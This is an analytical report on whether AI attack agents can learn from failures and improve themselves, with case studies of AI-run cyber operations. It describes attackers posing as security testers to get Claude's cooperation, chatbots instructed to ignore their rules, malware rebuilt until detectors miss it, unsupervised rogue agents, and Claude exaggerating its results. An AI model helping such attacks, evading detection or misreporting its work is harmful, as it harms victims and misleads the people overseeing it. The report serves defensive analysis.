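*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), an analysis of automated penetration testing, distinguishes short-term memory, which helps an agent keep track of its current task, from long-term memory, which carries experience from one task to another. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes PentestGPT v2, which has a short-term memory designed to stop it forgetting earlier phases of the same attack.

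Other designers want experience to carry over. *Co-RedTeam* (2026) presents a security agent that keeps separate memories for types of flaw, broad strategies and specific technical actions. The separation makes sense because a strategy may work against many companies, while a detailed series of commands may work against only one.

The results of keeping such memories are mixed. Fan and colleagues also tested ACE, a method that builds one shared playbook from many different targets. Given four tries at each task, the agent with the playbook solved fewer tasks than the simple agent in 9 of 16 combinations of model and test, and averaged about two percentage points lower. On the penetration tests, the playbook helped one model by over 13 points and hurt another by almost 15. There were only 33 of those tests, so each difference comes from a handful of tasks. Still, attackers have little reason,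 based on these results, to expect a shared playbook to help.

The CTF study by Hugglestone and colleagues tested similar lessons. Their agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted 15 puzzles three times under each of four conditions, making 45 runs per condition. With only a description of its tools, it succeeded in 35 runs (77.8%). When the researchers added notes from earlier problem-solving sessions, it succeeded in 37 (82.2%). The difference of two runs could easily be due to chance.

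The test may have been too easy to show a benefit. The agent solved nine of the puzzles every time, whatever notes it had. On the other six, it succeeded in 8 of 18 runs without the notes and 10 of 18 with them. That is a larger difference in success rate than across all the puzzles, but the sample is too small to tell whether it is real.

*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a second analysis of the same runs, suggests that notes add little when an agent gets clear and immediate feedback from its tools, because it can correct itself as it goes. If this is right, notes should be more useful against real companies, where feedback is poor. But poor feedback also makes it harder to write accurate notes.

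Chacko and colleagues also warn of "false lesson propagation", in which an agent draws the wrong conclusion from a few attempts and then applies it where it doesn't belong. In their example, the agent had to solve a puzzle by measuring how long a program takes to respond. It succeeded in 2 of 3 runs with a set of attack templates, but in only 1 of 3 when it also had the notes, which they think pushed it towards an unsuitable technique. This is thin evidence, because the difference is one run and, according to Hugglestone and colleagues, the agent also tended towards that technique when it had no guidance on timing attacks. The danger is still plausible, since an attacker that gets into one company on a day when nobody is watching could easily conclude that its noisiest method is safe.

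Memory has helped more clearly in other studies. In *ASPIRE* (2026), which tests the security of AI agents rather than organisations, carrying experience from one run to the next improved the discovery of weaknesses by 5.6% and 7.4% in two comparisons. Outside security, *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that lessons from failures on 16 tasks raised an agent's success on 86 unseen tasks by 9 to 17 percentage points. The lessons helped only where the new tasks could still go wrong in the same ways.

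How widely a lesson from a break-in applies probably depends on what it is about. Lessons about the agent's own tools should apply everywhere. Lessons about a widely used product should apply wherever the same version is running, until a patch arrives. Lessons about one company's passwords, staff and network layout will be nearly useless at the next company, but could be very useful in a second attack on the same one.

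More experience may help an attacker find a lesson that applies to a new target. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found that programming agents did better with a larger store of memories covering more kinds of task. It also found that memories could mislead an agent when the new situation only looked similar, or when they falsely suggested that its solution worked. An attacker with records from a thousand companies would have more useful lessons than one with records from ten, but also more misleading ones to sort out.

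If the criminal group changed models, it could lose some of what it had learned. In tests on AI research tasks, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that a model benefited more from lessons it had written itself than from another model's. If that also holds for hacking, a group that replaces its model every few months may have to rewrite its notes each time. It could keep the raw records and have the new model draw its own conclusions from them.

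Nobody seems to have published a test of whether an agent that fails to break into some organisations gets better at breaking into others. There is strong evidence that agents learn when they can retry the same target, but only weak evidence that they learn when they have to move on to a new one. Real failures may be most useful for showing the group what the agent should practise. If the same product seems to keep stopping its attacks, the group can add that product to its imitation companies and train on it repeatedly, provided the product really was the cause.

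## Could its improvement sustain itself?

"Self-improvement" can mean several things. An attacking AI could adapt during an attack, improve between attacks, or produce a more capable successor. It can get better in the first two ways for months without improving itself in any strong sense. To produce a more capable successor, it would have to do the work of AI researchers by finding a better way to train a model, carrying out the training and checking that the result is better.

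Only building a successor resembles *recursive self-improvement*, because a better successor might build a still better one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note that some people apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and others only to one that has fully automated the process. They ask instead whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee this, because good ideas might become harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them.

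### Improving at home or in the field

In their report on HACCAs, Ee and colleagues weigh the trade-offs between improving a system at runtime and improving it through training. Most runtime improvements don't require expertise in machine learning. The operators or the system itself can add better tools, allow more time for reasoning, divide the work differently among copies, or let the copies share what they find. The system could also pass jobs to other AI services or to people it hires online.

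Runtime changes mostly draw out ability the model already has, though the gains can be large. Ee and colleagues mention that GPT-5 did much better inside the security company XBOW's penetration-testing platform than OpenAI's own tests had suggested. But they doubt that a better scaffold can help a model with a subject it has no knowledge of. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since the worm built by Guan and colleagues exploited flaws it had found in advisories only at runtime. The worm still needed enough general skill to turn an advisory into an attack, and more advisories wouldn't have given it that skill.

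These improvements also have drawbacks. Longer reasoning takes more computing power, slows the attack down and may set off an alarm on a stolen machine, and beyond some point it adds little. Self-replication adds capacity but not skill, so extra copies help much more with work that splits up easily, such as looking for flaws in many programs, than with taking over one network step by step.

Training can add more capability, but it takes far more computation. Ee and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning even a moderately sized model might take thousands of hours of processor time, while building a new leading model takes hundreds of millions of hours. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million hours on H100 processors. A gang with a hundred H100s would need about 280 years to complete that training. Training also requires suitable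 data and specialists, and it may make a model forget some of what it learned before.

Ee and colleagues expect operators to make most improvements in their own laboratory, where they can test each change before sending out a new version. A system that rewrites its own scaffold during an operation may break something and be detected, so operators might forbid it to modify itself in the field. A system that has lost contact with its operators has more reason to take the risk, because nobody can send it an update.

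Most likely, then, attacks would supply the records and people at home would use them to build a better system. The system would keep improving only as long as those people kept working on it, unless an AI took over their job.

### A simple model of the loop

In the earlier example of a system whose gains halve each time, the first round of learning added 10 points, the next added 5, and the total never passed 20. More generally, if the first round adds *g* points and each later round adds *r* times as much as the one before, the total after *n* rounds is:

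*total gain* = g × (1 − r^n) ÷ (1 − r)

If the ratio *r* is below 1, the total levels off at *g* ÷ (1 − *r*). If *r* is exactly 1, every round adds another *g* points. If *r* is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

| Ratio between rounds | Gain after 5 rounds | Gain after 20 rounds | Eventual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| 0.9 | 41 points | 88 points | 100 points |
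| 1 | 50 points | 200 points | no limit |
| 1.1 | 61 points | 573 points | no limit |

(The points have to come from an open-ended scale. A success rate can't go above 100%, so it would flatten out however good the system became.)

The last three rows look fairly similar after five rounds, although one loop will level off and another will keep accelerating. Noisy tests would make them hard to tell apart. A few good rounds of learning are therefore weak evidence that improvement will last, and the ratio may also change over time.

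Outside help can also make a weak loop look self-sustaining. Suppose the group's programmers contribute 10 points of improvement every round, and each round's gain produces a further gain half its size in the next round. The gains are 10 points, then 15, then 17.5, and they level off at 20 points a round, twice what the programmers contribute alone. But if the programmers leave, the gains halve every round, because the ratio of each gain to the one before it is only 0.5 without their help.

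### Where self-training levels off

A system that invents its own practice tasks seems to need less outside help. In one common design, a single model acts as both a *proposer*, which writes problems, and a *solver*, which attempts them. As the solver improves, the proposer can write harder problems, so in principle new practice tasks never run out.

In practice, improvement often stalls. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the proposer's problems stopped becoming more varied early in training, at about the stage where earlier research had found that the solver stopped improving. Standard measures of variety didn't detect this, so a group relying on them could keep paying for training long after it had stopped helping.

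Researchers disagree about the cause. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes one study that identified the cause as a problem generator hacking its reward, and another that found stability depended more on how generated tasks were selected for training than on the design of the reward. It also cites evidence that reinforcement learning with a reliable verifier mainly makes a model better at using reasoning it could already produce before that training. If so, some training has the same limitation as a better scaffold, and Ee and colleagues' distinction between runtime and training-time gains is less clear than it seems.

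Self-training can even make a model worse. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reviews studies in which models succeeded more often on the first try but gave less varied answers and did worse on unfamiliar problems. Some drifted towards easier problems. In an extreme case, models trained for a long time on agreement among their own answers learned to ignore the question and give a fixed reply. The hacking experiments described earlier showed milder versions of these problems. Wei and colleagues' model made less varied attempts after ten training passes through its successes, and Normann and colleagues had to stop training early to keep their model good at unfamiliar machines.

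An attacker's loop might last longer than these, because most of the experiments concern reasoning problems, where a model often has no reliable way to check its answers, while a break-in can be checked reliably. But confirming that an attack worked doesn't show whether the practice company is useful for training. A generator rewarded for making difficult companies could produce ones that nobody could break into, or ones that are difficult in ways that real networks aren't. The group would need another way to reject these, such as comparing them with records from real attacks.

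Loss of variety may also be avoidable. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports "sustainable self-improvement" using a method that penalises repetition and measures variety by the skills a problem requires. The method relies on expressing problems as code, and the researchers warn that it may not suit subjects that are hard to formalise. Much of hacking is easy to express as code, so a similar method might help an attacker. The result gives a reason to doubt that the plateaus are inevitable, but a longer run of gains could still occur with a ratio of 0.9.

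### How far the AI laboratories have got

If AI can already build better AI unaided, the first signs should appear at the leading laboratories, which have far more chips and researchers than any attacker. Their models have become useful research assistants. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

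In September 2026 Anthropic also published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which rates how much of its AI research Claude does on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" corresponds to AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. None of the work had reached AL5.

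The growth from February to August is striking, but the 26% comes from a prototype index that Anthropic built from its own internal records. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to rate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The figure also measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If Claude led every easy task but people were still stuck on the hard ones, the next model might arrive no sooner.

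Anthropic was more cautious about speed. Its August 2026 risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in an unpublished version. There, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

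#### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop could sustain itself. They measure a model's capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and multiply three quantities:

*loop strength* = return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

The result works much like the ratio in the simple model, with gains measured as percentages. If all outside inputs stayed fixed, AI progress would keep accelerating if the result were above 1 and gradually slow down if it were below 1.

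They estimate the return to research by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. Data on models' scores and the computing power used to train them suggest that the final quantity is about 6.5. So the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

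The observed figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's staff have since reported being about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold increase over 16 points comes to 9% a point, which makes the loop's strength a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops appear to be getting stronger.

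This calculation is rough, as the researchers acknowledge. Nobody outside the laboratories has good data on how much a better model adds to research, and the calculation assumes that progress in algorithms doesn't depend on bigger computers. If it does, improvement would stall sooner once a laboratory stopped adding chips.

#### METR's findings in November

Seven weeks later, METR published the results of more than eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress.

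Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

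METR's findings are compatible with those of Cunningham and colleagues, because METR measured how fast progress was while Anthropic kept adding chips and people, and Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if it stopped. In the simple model, a loop with a ratio of 0.5 doubles the speed of progress while outside help is steady, but would die away without that help.

Even so, the September estimate may already be out of date. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham and colleagues' arithmetic, that doubling would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model were no more than about five ECI points better. But the reports came from informal polls and interviews, and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Making each person 12 times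 as productive also doesn't produce 12 times as much research if everyone is waiting for chips to run experiments on.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi treats METR's report as a warning and argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI still can't make the most important contributions to training a model without help. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). On the public evidence, even the best-resourced improvement loop still needs people, although that could change quickly.

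### Could an attacker close the loop?

A laboratory's loop works because coding and research skills improve the current model and also help to build the next one. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these skills from abilities that may be valuable but don't feed back into AI research. Breaking into companies is mostly the second kind, because getting better at finding passwords doesn't make a model better at designing a training run.

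Theft could fund further improvement. A laboratory can use better models to earn more revenue and spend it on more chips, and a criminal group could do the same with ransoms. The strength of such a loop is the product of the strengths of its steps, so one weak step makes the whole loop weak. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% more skill brings in 5% more money, which buys 5% more computing, which adds 1% more skill. The initial 10% gain then leads to a further gain of only 1%, so the loop's strength is 0.1.

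The attacker could also steal computing power directly. Hijacked cloud accounts might be useful for practice attacks, because each machine can run a separate attempt. They are much worse for training a large model, which requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange data and stay available for months. An owner who notices a huge bill or busy chips can cut the thief off. Even 10,000 stolen H100s would need nearly three years to repeat Grok 4's training.

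Stolen research may be more valuable, and a system that is good at breaking into organisations could try to steal it from an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest on experiments. An attacker who stole the results could skip many of those experiments. Anthropic evidently worries about a similar risk, since McCandlish said the company redacted METR's report partly to avoid giving others "a roadmap" for going faster.

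But stealing research mostly transfers someone else's progress to the attacker. The attacker would make one large gain, then have to keep breaking in to benefit from new discoveries, so its progress would depend on the laboratory's. Ee and colleagues do think that, if a company's security is weak enough, a rogue system would find it more practical to interfere with the company's AI development than to assemble the chips for a successor itself.

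Security tasks have a clear reward signal, which also helps the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues expect any self-sustaining acceleration to appear first where answers are easy to check. AI could also ease the shortage of researchers. If an open-weight model could do the work that Claude now leads at Anthropic, a group could run its own research assistants on private hardware, without a developer monitoring them. The group would still need someone who could judge whether the assistants' work was useful.

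A clear reward for a narrow skill, however, may produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". One reason is a low ceiling. A program that already runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient, and a system that already gets into half of its practice companies can at most double its success rate before it must find harder ones. Another reason is a bottleneck. If a job has two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing, making one of them ten times as efficient makes the whole job only 1.8 times as efficient. An attacker's bottleneck could well be evasion, the skill on which real attacks give the poorest feedback.

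An attacker would also have to grow quickly to keep up with the leading laboratories. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, these laboratories have been doubling or tripling their staff each year, while the total stock of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3. A criminal group can't recruit openly, and every extra employee or rented data centre makes it easier to find. A state could overcome some of these obstacles, since it can hire people legally and protect a large data centre. But it would then be running its own frontier laboratory, and hacking would be a minor part of the improvement loop.

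Ee and colleagues think it implausible that a rogue HACCA could train a more capable successor with current methods. They estimate that training a leading model costs roughly $100 million to $1 billion, and the system, like human developers, might fail to pass its aims on to the model it trained. They are less sure about cheaper improvements, such as better scaffolds, fine-tuning and small specialised models, which might make an attacker much more dangerous. AI companies can use all of these too, so a rogue system would probably get ahead of them only if they slowed down. A slowdown is less far-fetched than when they wrote, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for a voluntary one and several other laboratories have supported him.

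The objections are therefore much stronger against an attacker that builds its own successors than against one that improves between attacks. A well-organised group could probably get several useful rounds of improvement from its failures and practice companies. To sustain the gains, it would have to keep finding new sources of difficult tasks, chips and expertise, which successful break-ins don't reliably supply.

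### Waiting for a better model

A group can avoid most of these problems by letting other people improve its model. Whenever a developer publishes a better open-weight model, the group downloads it, connects it to the existing scaffold and tests it against the imitation companies. If the new model does better than the old one, the group keeps it. If not, it has lost only the cost of the test and can wait for the next release.

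In the simple model of the loop, all of this counts as outside help. Even if the ratio were zero, meaning that no gain led to any further gain, the system would still improve with every good release. It wouldn't be self-improving, let alone self-sustaining. A company under attack couldn't easily tell the difference, since it would only see the attacks getting better.

The group's own work still matters, because a good scaffold can make an older model outperform a newer one. But some of that work may not carry over to a new model. Instructions that stop one model from repeating a command may hinder a model that never did so, and the new weights may need different hardware. The group can reuse its imitation companies, but once the models break into nearly all of them, the group can no longer use them to tell which of two good models is better.

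Such a group would also benefit from any acceleration at the frontier, after a delay. If the best laboratories now progress twice as fast and open-weight developers follow six months behind, the group's system would improve twice as fast too. But those six months would contain what used to be a year's progress, so the group would fall further behind the best closed models even as its attacks improved faster. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers may mean that other developers haven't sped up as much as Anthropic, although METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities.

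This route depends entirely on developers continuing to publish weights. If they stopped, the group would still have the models it had already downloaded, and could keep improving the scaffold and practising until neither produced further gains.

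## What have attackers built so far?

Attackers have built plenty of software around AI models, but no public report seems to show a model trained specifically for attacks breaking into an organisation. Where investigators could identify the model behind a break-in, it was a general-purpose model that a laboratory had made for other work. The best-known system whose maker claimed to have trained it for crime is one of the oldest and weakest.

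### Chatbots sold to criminals

In July 2023 the email-security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot sold on a hacking forum as a kind of ChatGPT without the refusals. Its developer said he had taken GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021, and trained it further on data about malware. That would count as malicious fine-tuning, but nobody seems to have verified his claim. WormGPT only produced text, such as scam emails and code snippets, so a person still had to carry out the attack. The developer closed it that August after it attracted a lot of publicity.

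FraudGPT went on sale the same summer, and researchers never firmly established which model it ran on. In 2025, after the original WormGPT was gone, the security company Cato Networks examined two newer chatbots that used its name. One was xAI's Grok with instructions to ignore its usual rules, and the other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

By 2026 criminals were selling access to general models more openly. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes underground shops that offer leading models, some with their refusals bypassed, for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Buyers can't be sure what they are getting, so a criminal's advertisement is poor evidence that anyone has trained a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports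 that one group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Claude logins.

### Agents that break in

The systems that have broken into organisations are agents. The table covers the best-documented ones, all from 2025 and 2026. The GTG numbers are Anthropic's labels for groups it has caught misusing its models.

| Case | Weights trained to attack? | What people decided | What carried over to later targets | Result |
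|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese espionage | No (Claude) | Targets, when to attack, what to steal | Campaign notes, but no reported lessons | Got into a handful of about 30 targets |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | No (Claude) | Targets, changes to the workflow | Malware rebuilt after detection | Took mail from at least eight organisations |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage | No (Claude) | Much of the hands-on intrusion | Saved findings and knowledge of flaws | Got data or access from at least three of about 50 targets |
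| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminal | No (Claude) | Targets and limits of each attack | One successful route, reused | Stole an AI vendor's keys, but never reached the model it wanted |
| GTG-50029, lone activist | No (Claude) | Targets | Tools and stolen keys | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
| JadePuffer, ransomware | Model not named | Victim, equipment, first passwords | Unknown | Destroyed a database |
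| exploit_agent, web attacks | Unknown for its local models | The setup | Unknown | Unclear which break-ins were its own |
| Symantec's "Skynet" agent | No (other people's models) | Goals and tools | Stolen models and keys, by design | Unknown |

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) confirms only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means five, the group broke into about one target in six.

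The attackers built a scaffold that split each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Almost all the hacking tools were ordinary open-source software, and most of the group's own programming went into connecting them to the model.

Based on the speed, volume and pattern of the group's requests, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Those are a better measure of how active the model was than of how much each action mattered. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords inside a network and made the final decision about what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the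 attack.

Claude often exaggerated its results. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything. This is a problem if such a system is meant to learn from experience. Trying something in an attack shows whether it works, but that helps only if the system uses the result. A group that trained a model on Claude's own account of its successes would reward some of its failures.

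The scaffold kept detailed records, so the attackers could resume a campaign after several days or apparently hand a compromised network to another team. Anthropic doesn't report that the system used lessons from one victim to attack the next.

#### How good is the evidence?

Security researchers complained that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's account. The company named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other organisations look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get a model to cooperate so much when it often frustrated other users. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, and its report recommends that security teams use more of it.

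Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* accepts Anthropic's account but notes that the attackers used familiar tools and that checking Claude's claims slowed them down. Irregular tests models for AI laboratories, so it isn't entirely independent.

The doubts apply most strongly to the percentage and the word "autonomous", and less to whether the campaign happened at all. Anthropic's later reporting is easier to check, because its September 2026 report includes technical traces for several groups and Microsoft had separately described one of GTG-20006's methods in July 2026.

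### A year later

That September report covers groups that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic thinks GTG-1002's way of working has now spread to every type of attacker it investigated. The lone activist, GTG-50029, got into a third of the organisations on their target list. GTG-10007 included two undergraduates at a Chinese university. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) had already questioned, in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, whether an attacker's technical sophistication is still a good guide to how dangerous they are.

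All these groups used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and there is no sign that they had trained a model for their attacks. Anthropic also found a case of illicit *distillation* (training one model on another's answers) involving its most capable models. It lists distillation separately from cyber operations, and copying a model's general ability is different from training one to break into organisations.

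Several groups built loops that learn in the runtime sense. GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to the Russian group known as Midnight Blizzard, had agents check whether security products could detect its malware. If one could, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. Real attacks give poor feedback on evasion, so the group made its own verifier. The verifier covers only known security products, though, and can't show whether a person watching the network would notice something odd. The loop also mainly restores the group's earlier ability to evade those products, which is closer to maintenance than to growing skill.

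GTG-10007 practised on targets it could reset. Its agents looked for flaws in copies of security products in its own laboratory, tested attacks on them, revised the attacks that failed and saved what they learned. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. That is impressive if most of them were real, but Anthropic describes them only as possible. The group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in one major security product, and tried to exploit similar products used by government organisations.

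In the clearest case of transfer between organisations, the attackers built on a success rather than a failure. GTG-50020 found a way to extract passwords and keys from an AI vendor's testing system. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with similar methods, making small changes for each one. Anthropic doesn't say how many were compromised. The group's stated goal was to use an unreleased Claude model, but it tried more than a dozen ways to reach one and all of them failed.

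None of this evidence shows that a system succeeded more often as it gained experience. The activist's 14 successes out of 42 could have come mostly from picking easy targets, and Anthropic doesn't say whether later attempts went better than earlier ones. To test for learning, someone would need to know the order of the attacks, the difficulty of each target and what changed between attacks.

The speed of these attacks is easier to establish. One of the criminal groups in the report used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in 34 hours. The attackers had first broken into a supplier that served all of these organisations, so this was closer to one successful break-in than to 40 separate ones.

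### Symantec's "Skynet" agent

In the summer of 2026, Symantec ran a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model on the internet. An attack agent found the decoy and sent its full instructions for the model to carry out. Infosecurity Magazine reported that these included about 74 tools and permission to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The operators called this unsupervised mode "Skynet". The tools could search for victims, exploit known kinds of flaw, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's computer.

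Because the decoy didn't run any of the tools, outsiders don't know how well the agent works. Its instructions set a limit of 100,000 actions, but it might have got stuck after fifty. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests during the study, but Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that most came from people or programs looking for open models or trying stolen keys, so the total isn't a count of this agent's attacks.

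Some news coverage overstated the evidence. The summary at the top of TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* presents the agent as having stolen passwords and recruited new AI systems, but the article itself says Symantec didn't report how many victims the agent had compromised.

Symantec pointed out a feature resembling a self-sustaining loop. The agent had tools for finding more exposed models and leaked keys, so each break-in could provide the resources for the next. If the loop works, the agent gains computing power but doesn't become more skilled, unless it happens to find a stronger model that somebody else has built.

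Researchers at SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026). About half could take actions through tools as well as write text. Infobae also reports that the security company Zenity Labs caught three operators using exposed model servers between March and May. One of them directed an attack framework at a working French auction site, so Symantec's agent isn't the only one of its kind.

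### Ransomware, spyware and automatic exploits

Another agent clearly did damage. The security company Sysdig called JadePuffer the first ransomware operation run entirely by a language model. But ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports that a person chose the victim, set up the equipment and obtained the first passwords. The model then moved through the network, took over a database and encrypted it. When one login failed, the model had a working fix 31 seconds later.

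The attack was badly executed as extortion. The ransom note contained a Bitcoin address that appears in many online tutorials, which the model may have recalled from its training. Paying also wouldn't have recovered the victim's data, because of how the model had handled the encryption key. A verifier that checked only whether the files were encrypted would still have counted the attack as a success. A criminal who wants money needs a verifier that checks for payment, and that feedback may take weeks or never arrive.

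Other attackers have built malware that uses a model to make decisions. PROMPTSPY, an Android program that the security company ESET identified in February 2026, sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini and gets back instructions on where to tap or swipe. The Next Web reported that it does this without human supervision. This makes it more flexible than a program with a fixed list of actions, but the model runs on Google's servers and its weights don't change when the malware runs on a new phone.

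In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google also described the first attacker it had seen using a zero-day exploit (the most valuable kind) that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a broader shift among attackers that spring, from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use.

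The most autonomous case on record is probably exploit_agent, which Google reported in November 2026. Its operator had left a server exposed on the internet. The software on it waited for updates to popular web applications, worked out which flaw each update fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws with no human involved.

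It isn't clear how well exploit_agent worked. The server also held data stolen from victims, but Help Net Security doesn't say whether it was taken using exploit_agent or the more conventional attack tools on the same server. A note in the settings described the system as a "pilot". Models often produce exploits that don't work, and hundreds of useless ones appeared online after patches for two flaws came out in October. An automated system can at least find out which exploits fail by running them. Google also found that the attack frameworks now in use leave traces that make them easier to catch, which fits the test results in which models were much better at breaking in than at hiding.

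### Why train a model when you can borrow one?

A sceptic could fairly conclude from these cases that attackers have little reason to train their own models. They can already use better models than they could make, often at someone else's expense. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated thefts of AI access that ran up charges of more than $100,000 in a day and, in the worst case, $1 million in total. A gang that spent the same sum training its own model on practice attacks might end up with a weaker one. When the group GTG-50020 wanted a more capable attacker, it tried to steal access to an unreleased general model.

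Even GTG-1002, a state-backed group, made the same choice. It used Claude, an American company's model, although Ee and colleagues noted in Just Security that this risked exposing the operation. Claude was presumably good enough, or convenient enough, to be worth the risk.

But that choice exposed the group to Anthropic, which banned its accounts, warned the organisations it had attacked and published a description of its methods. Refusals also slowed attackers down, and the models they used weren't always the best available. Anthropic found no cyber misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. An attacker who values secrecy, or can't use the strongest models, has good reason to want a system that no company can watch or switch off.

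That is a reason to run an open-weight model privately, but not necessarily to train one. Training would have to make the model noticeably better to justify the extra work. The exploit_agent server was connected to both local models and leading commercial ones, so at least one attacker already uses both kinds. Google's published findings don't show whether anyone had trained the local models further.

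Training makes more sense for malware that carries its own model. PROMPTSPY stops receiving instructions if Google blocks its requests. Ee and colleagues describe a possible alternative, in which a small model on a compromised machine reads the files there and sends the attacker only the useful ones. Such a model would have to be small enough to run on the victim's hardware and would need only a few skills, and specialised training has worked best under those conditions.

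States have another motive. Ee and colleagues cite Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who found that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as the operators used up their prepared resources. A state that expects a long conflict might pay a great deal for an AI attacker that doesn't depend on a few skilled people. It could build a better scaffold, train a model, or do both.

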